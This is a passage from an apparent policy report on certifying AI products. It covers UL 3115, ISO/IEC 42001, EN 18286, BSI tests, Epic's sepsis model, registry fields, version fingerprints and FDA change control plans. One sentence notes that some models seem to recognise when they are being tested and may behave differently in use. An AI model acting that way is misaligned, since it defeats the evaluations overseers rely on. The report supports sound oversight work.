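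UL 3115 covers software as well as physical products. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* gives examples ranging from fault detection in machinery and safety functions in circuit breakers to customer service programs built on large language models. UL intends the outline to be used alongside a product's own standard, so a circuit breaker that used AI to decide when to trip would still need to meet UL 489, the ordinary standard for such breakers.

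Evaluators look at three areas: technical, which includes reliability, risk management and quality management; ethical, which includes bias and privacy; and governance, which includes documentation and how the supplier manages the product over its life. They first agree on the intended use and the requirements that apply. They then assess the product and its screens, including any controls for overriding the AI, and review the supplier's evidence. A product that passes may be eligible for the UL Mark.

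UL announced the first two certificates on 12 March 2026. One went to Qcells, an energy company, for software that manages power at data centres. The software forecasts generation, demand and grid conditions, coordinates the site's own power sources and advises the operators. The other went to Omniconn Platform 4.0, which connects a building's sensors and controls so that staff can monitor them together and automate some of the controls, including those for cooling.

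According to UL Solutions (2026), the assessments confirmed that both systems were robust, reliable, transparent and accountable, and that they kept people in control. The announcement gives no error rates, test conditions or pass marks, so an authority can't learn from it how large the Qcells software's forecasting errors were or what UL would have considered too large.

The certificate's scope is also a little unclear. One passage describes it as awarded to the Qcells energy management system, and another as awarded to an "optimization agent" within that system. The difference could matter to a data centre that uses other parts of the software, so its operator would need to read the certificate itself.

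### Document review or testing?

UL's announcements of the service and of its first certificates both refer to testing. But in the interview, published in May 2026, Slone said that UL was delivering its AI services "entirely through document review" and that "physical testing is not taking place". Customers submitted documents showing how they had built their systems.

Slone was describing services that evaluate and certify AI-enabled products and systems. They include UL 3115, the only AI certification discussed in the interview. Slone said the services worked this way "in their current form", so UL probably issued the March certificates in the same way, although the announcement doesn't say so.

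Later in the same interview, Slone said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier answer. Customers probably run the tests and UL reviews the records. UL Solutions described the relevant stage in much the same way on its service page in June 2026, as a review of "design and testing evidence". If "physical testing" meant only putting hardware on a laboratory bench, UL's staff could still run the software, but that would not fit a service delivered entirely through document review.

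In mid-2026, UL was probably still assessing products against UL 3115 by reviewing documents. UL could add its own tests at any time. An authority that finds a UL 3115 certificate should therefore ask whether UL ran the product and, if so, on what data and with what results.

A reviewer who reads only the supplier's documents about an AI system is like a laboratory that reads Schlage's records of its pull tests on the magnetic lock but never pulls on one. A careful reviewer could still learn a lot, for example that the supplier had never tested its program on children, or that nobody had authority to switch it off. But reviewers who see only what the supplier sends them can miss bad results, as the British Board of Agrément did when it certified the Grenfell cladding without the worst test result.

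According to Slone, a certificate shows that a particular version of a product met the requirements for a particular use at one point in time, not that the product is free of risk or permanently approved.

### Certificates for organisations

A vendor is more likely to show a hospital a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The certificate covers the vendor's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews, but does not cover any product.

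Revio, a firm that advises other businesses on cybersecurity and AI risk, was one of the first companies that A Good Certification Group, an Australian certifier, approved under the standard. Revio's chief executive told Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, that the firm did not want to ask clients to do something it hadn't done itself. That is a good reason to seek certification, but the certificate doesn't show whether any program Revio uses gives correct answers.

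A well-run company is probably more likely to notice when its product fails, so the certificate has some value to a buyer. It can't replace a test, as the fraud at PIP, the French implant maker, showed.

EN 18286, a European standard published in July 2026, comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to assessing the product. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) compares the two. The guide is by staff of BSI, Britain's national standards body, which also has a certification business. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor asks whether an organisation governs AI responsibly. An EN 18286 auditor asks whether the provider's quality system keeps each of a defined set of AI systems in line with EU law, from first design to retirement. The provider must have evidence for each system, including how it tested the system and how it handles serious incidents.

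Auditors under EN 18286 check that the provider has a sound process for deciding whether a program is accurate enough, but the provider makes the decision. Naderi and colleagues say that the standard is still not a procedure for assessing a product.

### Europe's unfinished standards

EN 18286 is the first part of a much larger plan for standards to support the EU's AI Act. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in medical devices, and relies on harmonised standards to spell out the technical details. The EU requests these standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and cites the finished ones in its Official Journal. If a system conforms to a cited standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding parts of the Act (a "presumption of conformity").

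European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines. Partly for that reason, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. They will now apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and from August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

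By October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard available. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition in July and described the standard as providing a presumption of conformity, nearly three months before the citation gave it that effect. A buyer should check the Official Journal to see whether a standard has this legal effect, just as an inspector checks the live directory instead of a brochure.

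The standards that would help most with testing are still missing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight and data quality among the areas for standards. Even a finished standard on accuracy may not contain a pass mark, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and no single figure would suit both a sepsis alarm and a program that sorts job applications. The standard might specify how to measure accuracy and leave the figure to the provider or to a standard for that kind of product.

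Under the Act, some certifiers do more than read documents. For AI in medical devices and similar products, a notified body examines the provider's technical documentation and can demand more evidence or further tests. Naderi and colleagues note that if the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. How often that happens will depend on what notified bodies accept, and without detailed standards they will largely have to decide that for themselves.

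By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It instead points developers to a code of practice, which does not give them the presumption of conformity.

Outsiders have also found the drafting hard to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A hospital that relies on a standard has an interest in knowing who argued for its requirements, especially if companies that will have to meet the standard were among them.

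### BSI's performance tests

Some certifiers run the AI systems they assess. In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models, and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The schemes differ in how closely the assessor examines the product.

The biometric scheme is for companies that need to comply with the AI Act. BSI gained accreditation in March 2026 to assess systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them into categories by their physical or behavioural traits. In the risk management scheme, assessors look at how the supplier identifies and controls a product's risks.

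*Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes BSI's independent tests of language models, which assess quality, safety and fitness for purpose against measurable criteria. The tests are for models that a customer has adapted, which are closer to what a hospital would buy. BSI also offers to audit and test AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, under a certification called AIUC.

Corsight, which makes facial recognition software, went through BSI's older performance assessment in early 2026. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* describes tests on controlled sets of data, checks for bias and tests with degraded data. Face matching suits this kind of testing because a tester can assemble pairs of photographs, knowing which pairs show the same person, and count the errors for men and women or in poor light. Several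 of BSI's measures come from published ISO/IEC documents on classification, bias, robustness and biometrics, so another laboratory could repeat much of the work.

This gives BSI a repeatable method, but it is less clear what a system must achieve to pass. BSI describes the assessment as verifying a supplier's claims about performance, bias and robustness. If so, the supplier largely chooses its own target, and a company that claims and achieves 90 per cent accuracy could pass as easily as one that claims and achieves 99 per cent. A police force or hospital would have to read the claim as well as the certificate and decide whether 90 per cent was good enough.

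### Two attempts to certify an art installation

Researchers in Austria applied a general catalogue of AI requirements from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to a real system. The catalogue is essentially a long questionnaire on fairness, reliability, transparency, human control, security and data protection. The assessor rates the risk in each area, sets objectives for the areas that matter and collects evidence that the system meets them.

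RIOT is an art installation that shows a film and changes it according to the viewer's mood. Its software uses a webcam to classify the viewer's face as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) assessed RIOT for reliability and fairness, and it failed on both. With better testing and documentation it could have passed on reliability, but it would still have failed on fairness because the developers had not chosen a way to measure fairness or decided which groups of people to compare.

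Nobody could produce the missing evidence because nobody was developing the software any more. The researchers also had to assume which version of the model the installation used. They found the catalogue well structured but slow and cumbersome to use.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a second attempt, in which the researchers rebuilt the model so that they could run and change it. The rebuilt version of the original chose the right emotion out of four about 54 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as random guessing would. The accuracy figures in the model's documentation had looked acceptable, but tests showed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a model that rated all four emotions equally likely.

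A second measure, entropy, confirmed this. Entropy is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all the options. The model's entropy was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

Autischer and colleagues conclude that the model was not dependable. That may be slightly too strong, since the model was right as often as its accuracy figures indicated. But nobody could have used its confidence scores to pick out doubtful cases for a person to check, as a hospital might want to do. An assessor working only from documents would have missed this unless the developer had measured it.

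The researchers then improved the model with more varied training images and a larger network. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent and average confidence to 79 per cent, and the model passed on both reliability and fairness. The minimum accuracy in this assessment was 60 per cent. An assessor who had set the minimum at 70 per cent, a reasonable figure for many purposes, would have failed the same model.

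The researchers were assessing their own work on an art project, so the result is weak evidence about how a commercial certifier would behave. But it shows how a pass depends on where people will use the system. The improved model was right only 46 per cent of the time for people over 70, against more than 68 per cent for younger people. In a care home, it would be wrong about most of the residents. The researchers could not find more training images of older faces, and passed the model partly because older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that the problem would have to be solved before the model was used in other settings.

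The schemes can be compared by asking what receives the certificate or assessment, and who decides what is good enough:

| Scheme | What it covers | What the assessor examines | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 1034, for comparison | A lock | The lock, in a laboratory | The standard |
| UL 3115 | An AI-based product | Documents, as of mid-2026 | UL, with no figures in its first announcement |
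| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Policies, controls and records | The standard, for management only |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality system for defined AI systems | Procedures, and evidence for each system | The standard, for management only |
| BSI performance assessment | An AI system | Results on test data | Apparently the supplier, through its claims |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | An AI system | Mainly documents, with tests if the assessor runs them | The assessor |

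### When a good result doesn't travel

A circuit breaker that trips correctly in a laboratory will probably trip correctly in an office, because electric current behaves the same way in both. The main differences, such as temperature, are well known, and the manufacturer can state limits for them. Hospitals, however, differ in their patients, their equipment and how their staff record information, and nobody has a complete list of the differences that could make an AI program work badly.

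The best-known example is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies patient record systems, built the program into its software, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 for the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

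Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

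Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it expected customers to do. Part of the gap also arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined the onset of sepsis differently. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra, Heiler and colleagues, 2024) later showed how much such choices matter. The model's AUC was 0.87 when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, but 0.62 when only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. The higher figure overstates how well the model predicts sepsis, because by the time of the later predictions doctors had often begun treatment, and the model could pick up signs of that in the record. A standard that didn't specify the timing would let a supplier report the higher figure.

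Different hospitals can get different results even with the same test. Lyons, Hofford, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared the Epic model at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs ranging from 0.55, which is close to useless, to 0.73. The model tended to do worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several other illnesses.

The share of alerts that are false can also differ between sites when the model is equally good at both. Suppose it catches 33 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 17 per cent of other patients, roughly as it did in Michigan. Among 1,000 patients of whom 70 have sepsis, it will raise about 23 correct alerts and 158 false ones, so 13 per cent are correct. On a ward where only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis, it will raise about 7 correct alerts and 167 false ones, so only 4 per cent are correct. Nurses there may reasonably start to ignore it.

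In 2022 Epic released a new version of the model with a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the health news site STAT. This was sensible, but it would create a problem for a registry. If every hospital trains its own version, a certificate for the version Epic released doesn't cover any of the versions in use. The certifier could assess Epic's training procedure, and each hospital would then have to test its own version, much as an inspector watches a fire alarm work in the finished building.

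Many hospitals don't test predictive models on their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein, Apathy and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, most of them from the company that supplied their patient records system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61 per cent had checked their accuracy on local data and 44 per cent had checked them for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to have done these checks. Poorer hospitals, which are the most likely to depend on someone else's certificate, are therefore less likely to find out if it doesn't hold for their patients.

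### Which AI functions can be tested like products

Product testing works for an AI function that does one narrow job, stays fixed after the test, and gives answers that someone can mark right or wrong. Examples include matching a face to a passport photograph, detecting a worn bearing from its vibration, and looking for one kind of fracture on an X-ray. A laboratory can collect a few thousand examples with known answers, run the program on them, and publish its error rates for each group of people or type of machine. For medical uses, the buyer would still need to run a smaller test on its own cases. The main thing these functions lack is an agreed pass mark, which a regulator or professional body could set without waiting for a general theory of safe AI.

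If the supplier changes the model, the results may no longer apply. A program that keeps learning from its users after installation starts changing on the first day of use, so its test results may not apply unless the supplier can switch the learning off.

Software that runs a building or manages power can pass a more limited test. A laboratory can check whether the software ever sets a temperature outside the permitted range, and whether it hands control back to the operator when a sensor fails. These are ordinary safety tests with clear answers, and an authority would learn more from them than from a statement that the system is robust. The laboratory can't certify in advance how much energy the software will save, because that depends on the site.

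Language models are harder to test because their users can ask almost anything. A tester can still measure how well a model performs in a narrow use. Ontario, for example, has scored the notes that AI scribes draft from medical consultations. Those scores are good evidence about similar consultations, but weaker evidence about consultations that involve a rare disease or an interpreter. Some recent models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in use.

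No current standard supports testing a general-purpose assistant, or an agent that can act across a hospital's computer systems, the way a laboratory tests a lock. There are too many possible tasks, and experts would disagree about the right answer for many of them. Evaluators can still usefully sample the tasks and try to make the system misbehave. A hospital could then approve the system for the sampled tasks and block its access to everything else.

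## Stating scope, standard and expiry for an AI system

A hospital that wants to use an AI system only for the tasks an evaluator has tested needs to know what those tasks were. A registry entry could describe them in about a page if the registry's designers ask for the right details. With the eleven fields below, an official should be able to accept or refuse a system without repeating the evaluation.

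| Field | What it should state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and product | The company legally responsible and the exact product name | Accepting one product on the strength of another's evaluation |
| Version and underlying model | The full version number, a fingerprint of the files, and the dated release of any model from another company | Assuming that last year's evaluation covers this year's software |
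| Intended use, users and setting | The task, who acts on the output, for which patients or equipment, and where | Giving a tool made for specialists to staff who can't spot its errors |
| Excluded uses | Uses that the evaluator did not test, and uses that failed | Treating silence as permission |
| Configuration and human review | Thresholds, connected systems, and decisions that a person must confirm | Switching off a safeguard on which the results depended |
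| Standard and edition | The document, its edition and the pass mark | Assuming that two listed products passed the same test |
| Evaluator | Its name and licence, who paid it, and whether it ran the product | Mistaking a review of documents for a test |
| Results and populations tested | Error rates and numbers of cases, by site and group | Assuming that a good average holds for everyone |
| Date, expiry and status | When the evaluator tested the product, when the listing ends, and whether it is still in force | Relying on a withdrawn certificate |
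| Permitted changes | Changes that keep the listing, and the tests they must pass | Refusing a harmless security fix, or accepting a new model as a routine update |
| Where to report faults | A contact at the registry and at the evaluator | Leaving a fault known only to the hospital that found it |

The supplier's name matters because a hospital needs to know which company must answer if a product harms someone. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties each system to at least one identified legal person. They are promoting their own design, which goes well beyond what a hospital needs.

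The entry should cover the whole product. Autischer and colleagues note that certification typically applies to entire systems, not isolated components, and that the Fraunhofer catalogue requires a well-defined object to assess. For a triage program, that object would include the language model, the supplier's instructions to it, any filters, and the screen the nurse sees. The entry should still name the model separately, because another company may replace it.

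Excluded uses need their own field because a description of the intended use always leaves doubtful cases. "Patients in the emergency department" might or might not include children. Separating untested uses from those that failed testing also helps, because a hospital could reasonably run its own study of an untested use but would need a very good reason to try one that had failed.

A result means little without the number of cases tested. If an entry reports 95 per cent accuracy for patients over 80, but the evaluator tested only 20 such patients, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent.

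Providers will have to submit less than this to the European Union's database of high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes, shows that providers must give the trade name, any other reference needed to identify the system, its intended purpose, its status, and the number and expiry date of any certificate from a notified body. There is no separate field for the version, the underlying model or the results for different groups.

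A reader may find some of this in the instructions for use, which most providers must also submit. The technical documentation must include the version and the accuracy for specific groups, but providers prepare it for authorities and notified bodies and do not have to submit it to the database. The status field shows only whether the system is on the market or in service, no longer on the market or in service, or recalled, with no option for a suspended certificate. The list of cryptographic modules that American agencies consult reports status better, since it marks each validation as active, historical or revoked.

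### Why expiry matters more than for a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker changes little after it leaves the factory, so UL can leave most of its listings undated without much harm. An AI system can change after the official has approved it, while keeping the same name and the same place on the nurse's screen. The supplier may send an update, or another company may alter a model on which the product depends. If that company doesn't rename the model, even the supplier may not notice the change at first.

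The AI Act deals with this partly through contracts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the July changes, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't expressly mention advance notice of changes to the model, so a hospital should ask the provider whether its agreement includes such notice.

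Even a static model can gradually lose accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions change, according to Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. Incident reports are unlikely to reveal this. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, the American database of harmful events involving devices can't capture gradual decline because it is not a reportable event. An expiry date at least ensures that someone checks the system again.

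### How often would the running version be listed?

Suppose that a supplier releases a new version every T days and the hospital installs it at once. An evaluator starts work on the day of release and takes t days. The new version therefore runs unlisted for the first t days, and then runs as a listed version until the next release. The share of time during which the hospital is running a listed version is:

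max(0, 1 − t/T)

If t is longer than T, the next version arrives before the evaluator has finished with the last one, so the share is zero.

| Days between versions (T) | Days to evaluate (t) | Share of time the running version is listed |
|---|---|---|
| 365 | 45 | 88% |
| 90 | 45 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 89% |
| 30 | 45 | None |
| 30 | 10 | 67% |

A registry would be of little help if, for example, a supplier released versions monthly and each evaluation took six weeks, because an official checking it would never find the version in use.

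The hospital could wait for each new version to be listed before installing it. It would always run a listed version, but every improvement would arrive t days late. With T at 90 and t at 45, the hospital would be one version behind for half the time. With T at 30, it would always be one or two versions behind, even if the evaluator could work on several versions at once. An evaluator who could handle only one at a time would have to skip every third release.

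Waiting for the listing can harm or protect patients, depending on what the update does. Suppose a fault makes a triage program underrate one urgent patient a week, and the supplier releases a fix. A hospital that waits 45 days for the listing will underrate about six more patients. But if the new version introduced the fault, waiting would protect about six patients, provided the evaluator caught it. A sensible rule would let hospitals install urgent fixes early, provided they could quickly return to the previous version.

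Suppliers can also help by combining monthly changes into a quarterly release, which raises T, and evaluators can help by keeping test cases ready and rerunning them automatically, which reduces t. Extending the certificate from two years to five would not change either figure.

### Fixed terms, expiry on change and planned changes

A registry can end a listing on a fixed date. The date is easy to check, and it ends listings for products that everyone has forgotten or that have become less accurate. But it stays the same however often a product is updated. A program that changed every 90 days would go through about 20 versions during a five-year certificate, and the evaluator might have seen only the first.

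Alternatively, the listing can cover only one exact version. The official then knows precisely what the evaluator tested, but correcting a spelling mistake on a help screen would leave the hospital with an unlisted product. Suppliers would also have a reason to put off useful improvements. Freyer and colleagues report that this already happens in Europe, where the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose model doesn't change. One of the paper's authors works for Philips, which makes medical devices, so the complaint comes partly from the industry that bears the cost.

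The evaluator can instead approve a range of changes in advance. It examines the current version and the supplier's plan for future ones, including the tests each must pass. Versions that follow the plan keep the listing. In the formula, T becomes the time between changes that fall outside the plan. If a supplier releases a version every 30 days and every third one falls outside the plan, T rises from 30 days to 90. With a 45-day evaluation, the share of time spent on a listed version rises from none to half.

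This is probably the best arrangement for a product that changes often, but it covers only changes that the supplier can foresee, and the supplier usually tests its own updates. A fixed end date is still useful because it limits how long the supplier can go without an outside check.

### Certificates under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act uses all three methods to some extent. Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate is valid for the period it states, up to five years for AI covered by product safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and four years for the uses that the Act itself lists. The notified body can extend the certificate at the provider's request, with each extension subject to the same limit, but it must re-assess the system first. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider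 corrects the problem by a deadline.

Many high-risk systems will have no certificate to expire, because for most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the Act has providers assess their own compliance without a notified body. Biometric systems are the exception, but their providers can also choose self-assessment if they have applied harmonised standards.

Article 44 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44*. The July changes did not amend it, but they postponed the requirements that a certificate would confirm. A system already on the market when those requirements take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A public hospital could therefore come across uncertified high-risk AI for several years, and a private hospital for longer.

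A certified system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The rule applies even if the system stays with its current deployer, and the July changes did not alter it.

Under the Act's certification procedure, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This sensibly avoids repeating a whole assessment for a small change, but it relies on the provider to recognise that a change could matter. An optimistic provider might not recognise this and so never report the change.

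Changes that the provider planned from the start don't count as substantial modifications. For systems that keep learning in use, the provider must have described these changes in the technical documentation and explained how the system will keep complying. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* says that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. It also says that European device law has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification", so a manufacturer of medical AI may have to judge the same update by two different tests. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a provision on planned changes to device law too, and legislators were still considering the proposal in August 2026.

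### Change control plans in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A later change may need a new application, but a manufacturer can avoid this for planned changes by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application.

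FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which the agency kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether updates are automatic, and whether every site will get the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
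- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application. The guidance, which is not binding, recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These might include retraining on new data from the same kinds of patient, or accepting images from another make of scanner. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not "blanket permission" for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling the device illegally.

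Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has been through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The manufacturer also had to confirm that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

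A registry should ask for every update to meet the same minimum performance target. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the previous version, ten updates could make the program ten points worse without breaking the rule.

Few manufacturers have used these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, according to research led by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis. The researchers called this a missed opportunity but could not identify why manufacturers weren't using the plans. One likely reason is that many devices don't change much. *AEGIS* describes AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation.

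Hospitals could also miss a change made under a plan. Among the devices whose plans covered notifying users, 70 per cent used the labelling or instructions and only 33 per cent used a message in the program itself (some used both). Busy staff are unlikely to reread the instructions after every update.

The FDA's authorisation letter gives the plan's title and version number, but the agency doesn't intend to review changes again if they are made under the plan. The letter can stay the same while the device goes through several versions. If a registry accepted such plans, it should require suppliers to add each new version and its test results to the entry before any hospital installed it.

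### A worked entry and three checks

The entry below is hypothetical. The companies, the product, the standard and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier and product | Example Health Software Ltd; SampleTriage |
| Version and underlying model | 4.2.1, file fingerprint beginning 7c1e; built on ModelCo Medical 3, release of 15 January 2027; runs on the hospital's own servers |
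| Intended use, users and setting | Suggests one of five urgency levels for adults arriving at a hospital emergency department; for triage nurses |
| Excluded uses | Not tested: patients under 18, telephone triage. Failed: patients who need an interpreter |
| Configuration and human review | Automatic updates off; a nurse confirms or changes every suggestion |
| Standard and edition | Example Triage Standard, 2nd edition; must catch at least 92% of patients who need immediate care |
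| Evaluator | Example Assurance, licensed for triage software; ran the product itself; paid by the supplier |
| Results and populations tested | 12,000 visits to six hospitals. Caught 564 of 600 patients who needed immediate care (94%), including 109 of 120 aged over 80 (91%). Wrongly flagged 11% of the others |
| Date, expiry and status | Tested February 2027; listed 1 April 2027; expires 31 March 2029; active |
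| Permitted changes | Security fixes that leave every test answer unchanged. Retraining on new adult visits, if the program still catches 92% overall and 90% of those over 80. Supplier adds each version here before release |
| Where to report faults | The registry's online form; a telephone line for anything that may have harmed a patient |

In June 2027, a hospital asks to use SampleTriage for adults in its emergency department. The official finds that the entry is active and the installed copy is version 4.2.1 with the right fingerprint. Automatic updates are off, and the program won't record an urgency level until a nurse confirms it. These details match the entry, so the official can accept the evaluation and move on to a small trial with the hospital's own patients. If many of those patients are over 80, the trial should include plenty of people that age, because the program did slightly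 worse with them.

In September, an official visits a second hospital and finds it running version 4.3.0. The supplier and product are the same, and the entry is still active, but it doesn't include version 4.3.0. In that version, the supplier replaced ModelCo Medical 3 with ModelCo Medical 4, which is not a permitted change. The hospital should go back to version 4.2.1 or stop using the program until the evaluator has tested version 4.3.0. If the hospital had been running version 4.2.2, retrained under the plan and added to the entry with its results, the official could have accepted it.

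**A use outside the scope.** A children's hospital has installed version 4.2.1 with all the right settings. The fingerprint matches and the listing is genuine, but the evaluator tested no children, so the official should refuse. The magnetic lock on the office's rear exit failed for much the same reason. The hospital could commission its own study, the counterpart of a field evaluation, but a good result would apply only to that hospital. A general hospital that sees a few 17-year-olds could more easily tell its nurses not to use the program for them.

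An official who checked only the product's name and status would have accepted all three.

### Confirming which version is running

The second check depended on knowing which version was running. The version number on the screen is useful, but the supplier controls it. The AI Act's certification procedure requires a certificate and its annexes to include, where applicable, the information needed "to allow for control of the AI system while in use", but it doesn't specify a technical method. The Act also provides for a digital CE mark that users can reach through the program's interface, but the mark doesn't have to show the version.

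If the program runs on the hospital's own servers, the official can use the file fingerprint, known technically as a cryptographic hash. This is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the contents of a file. Identical files always give the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. The check takes three steps:

1. The evaluator calculates the fingerprint of the files it tested, and the registry publishes it.
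2. The hospital's technical staff calculate the fingerprint of the installed files using the same formula.
3. The official compares the two.

The fingerprint must cover everything that affects the program's answers, including the model, its written instructions and its thresholds. If it covered only the model's file, a supplier could change the level at which the program raises an alert without changing the fingerprint. The hospital should calculate the fingerprint with its own tools, because an altered program could still report the original fingerprint.

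If the hospital retrains a program on its own patients' data, the program will not match the registry. The hospital then has to test its version, record that version's fingerprint, and watch for changes after that.

Many AI products run on the supplier's servers, where the hospital can't see the files. The simplest protection is a contract that requires the supplier to provide one dated version, give notice before changing it, and record the version with every result. The hospital would still have to trust the supplier to comply, though the supplier would be liable for a breach.

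Remote attestation offers stronger evidence. A security chip in the supplier's server records fingerprints of the software the server has loaded and signs the record. The hospital then compares the signed record with the registry entry. The supplier has to build its service to allow this, and the hospital has to trust the chip's maker. If the supplier's program sends questions to a model on another company's servers, the hospital needs the same evidence from that company.

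The hospital can also keep a private set of test cases and run them regularly. If an altered version gives a different answer in 1 per cent of cases, a set of 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one such case, and a set of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. This works best if the program always gives the same answer to the same question, which many language models don't. A changed answer is a reason to ask the supplier what has happened, but even if every answer is unchanged, the version may not be the same.

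Whichever method it uses, the hospital should store the version number with each patient's result. If the evaluator later finds a fault in version 4.2.1, the hospital can identify the patients assessed with that version and check whether any were harmed.

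## Software lists that public bodies already check

American public bodies already check official lists for some kinds of software instead of testing the software themselves. Three of these lists have existed for more than ten years, long enough to show how the system handles updates, delays and fraud.

| List | What it covers | Who evaluates the product | Who has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated cryptographic modules | Components that encrypt data | An accredited laboratory, then government reviewers | Federal agencies |
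| FedRAMP Marketplace | Cloud services | Usually an independent assessor, then government reviewers | Federal agencies |
| Certified Health IT Product List | Patient record software | An accredited laboratory and a certifier | Hospitals and clinicians reporting to Medicare |

### Encryption modules

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, such as a chip in a disk drive or a software library in a phone. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive but unclassified information must use modules validated to Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with its Canadian counterpart. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected, so an agency can't argue that an unlisted product is probably good enough.

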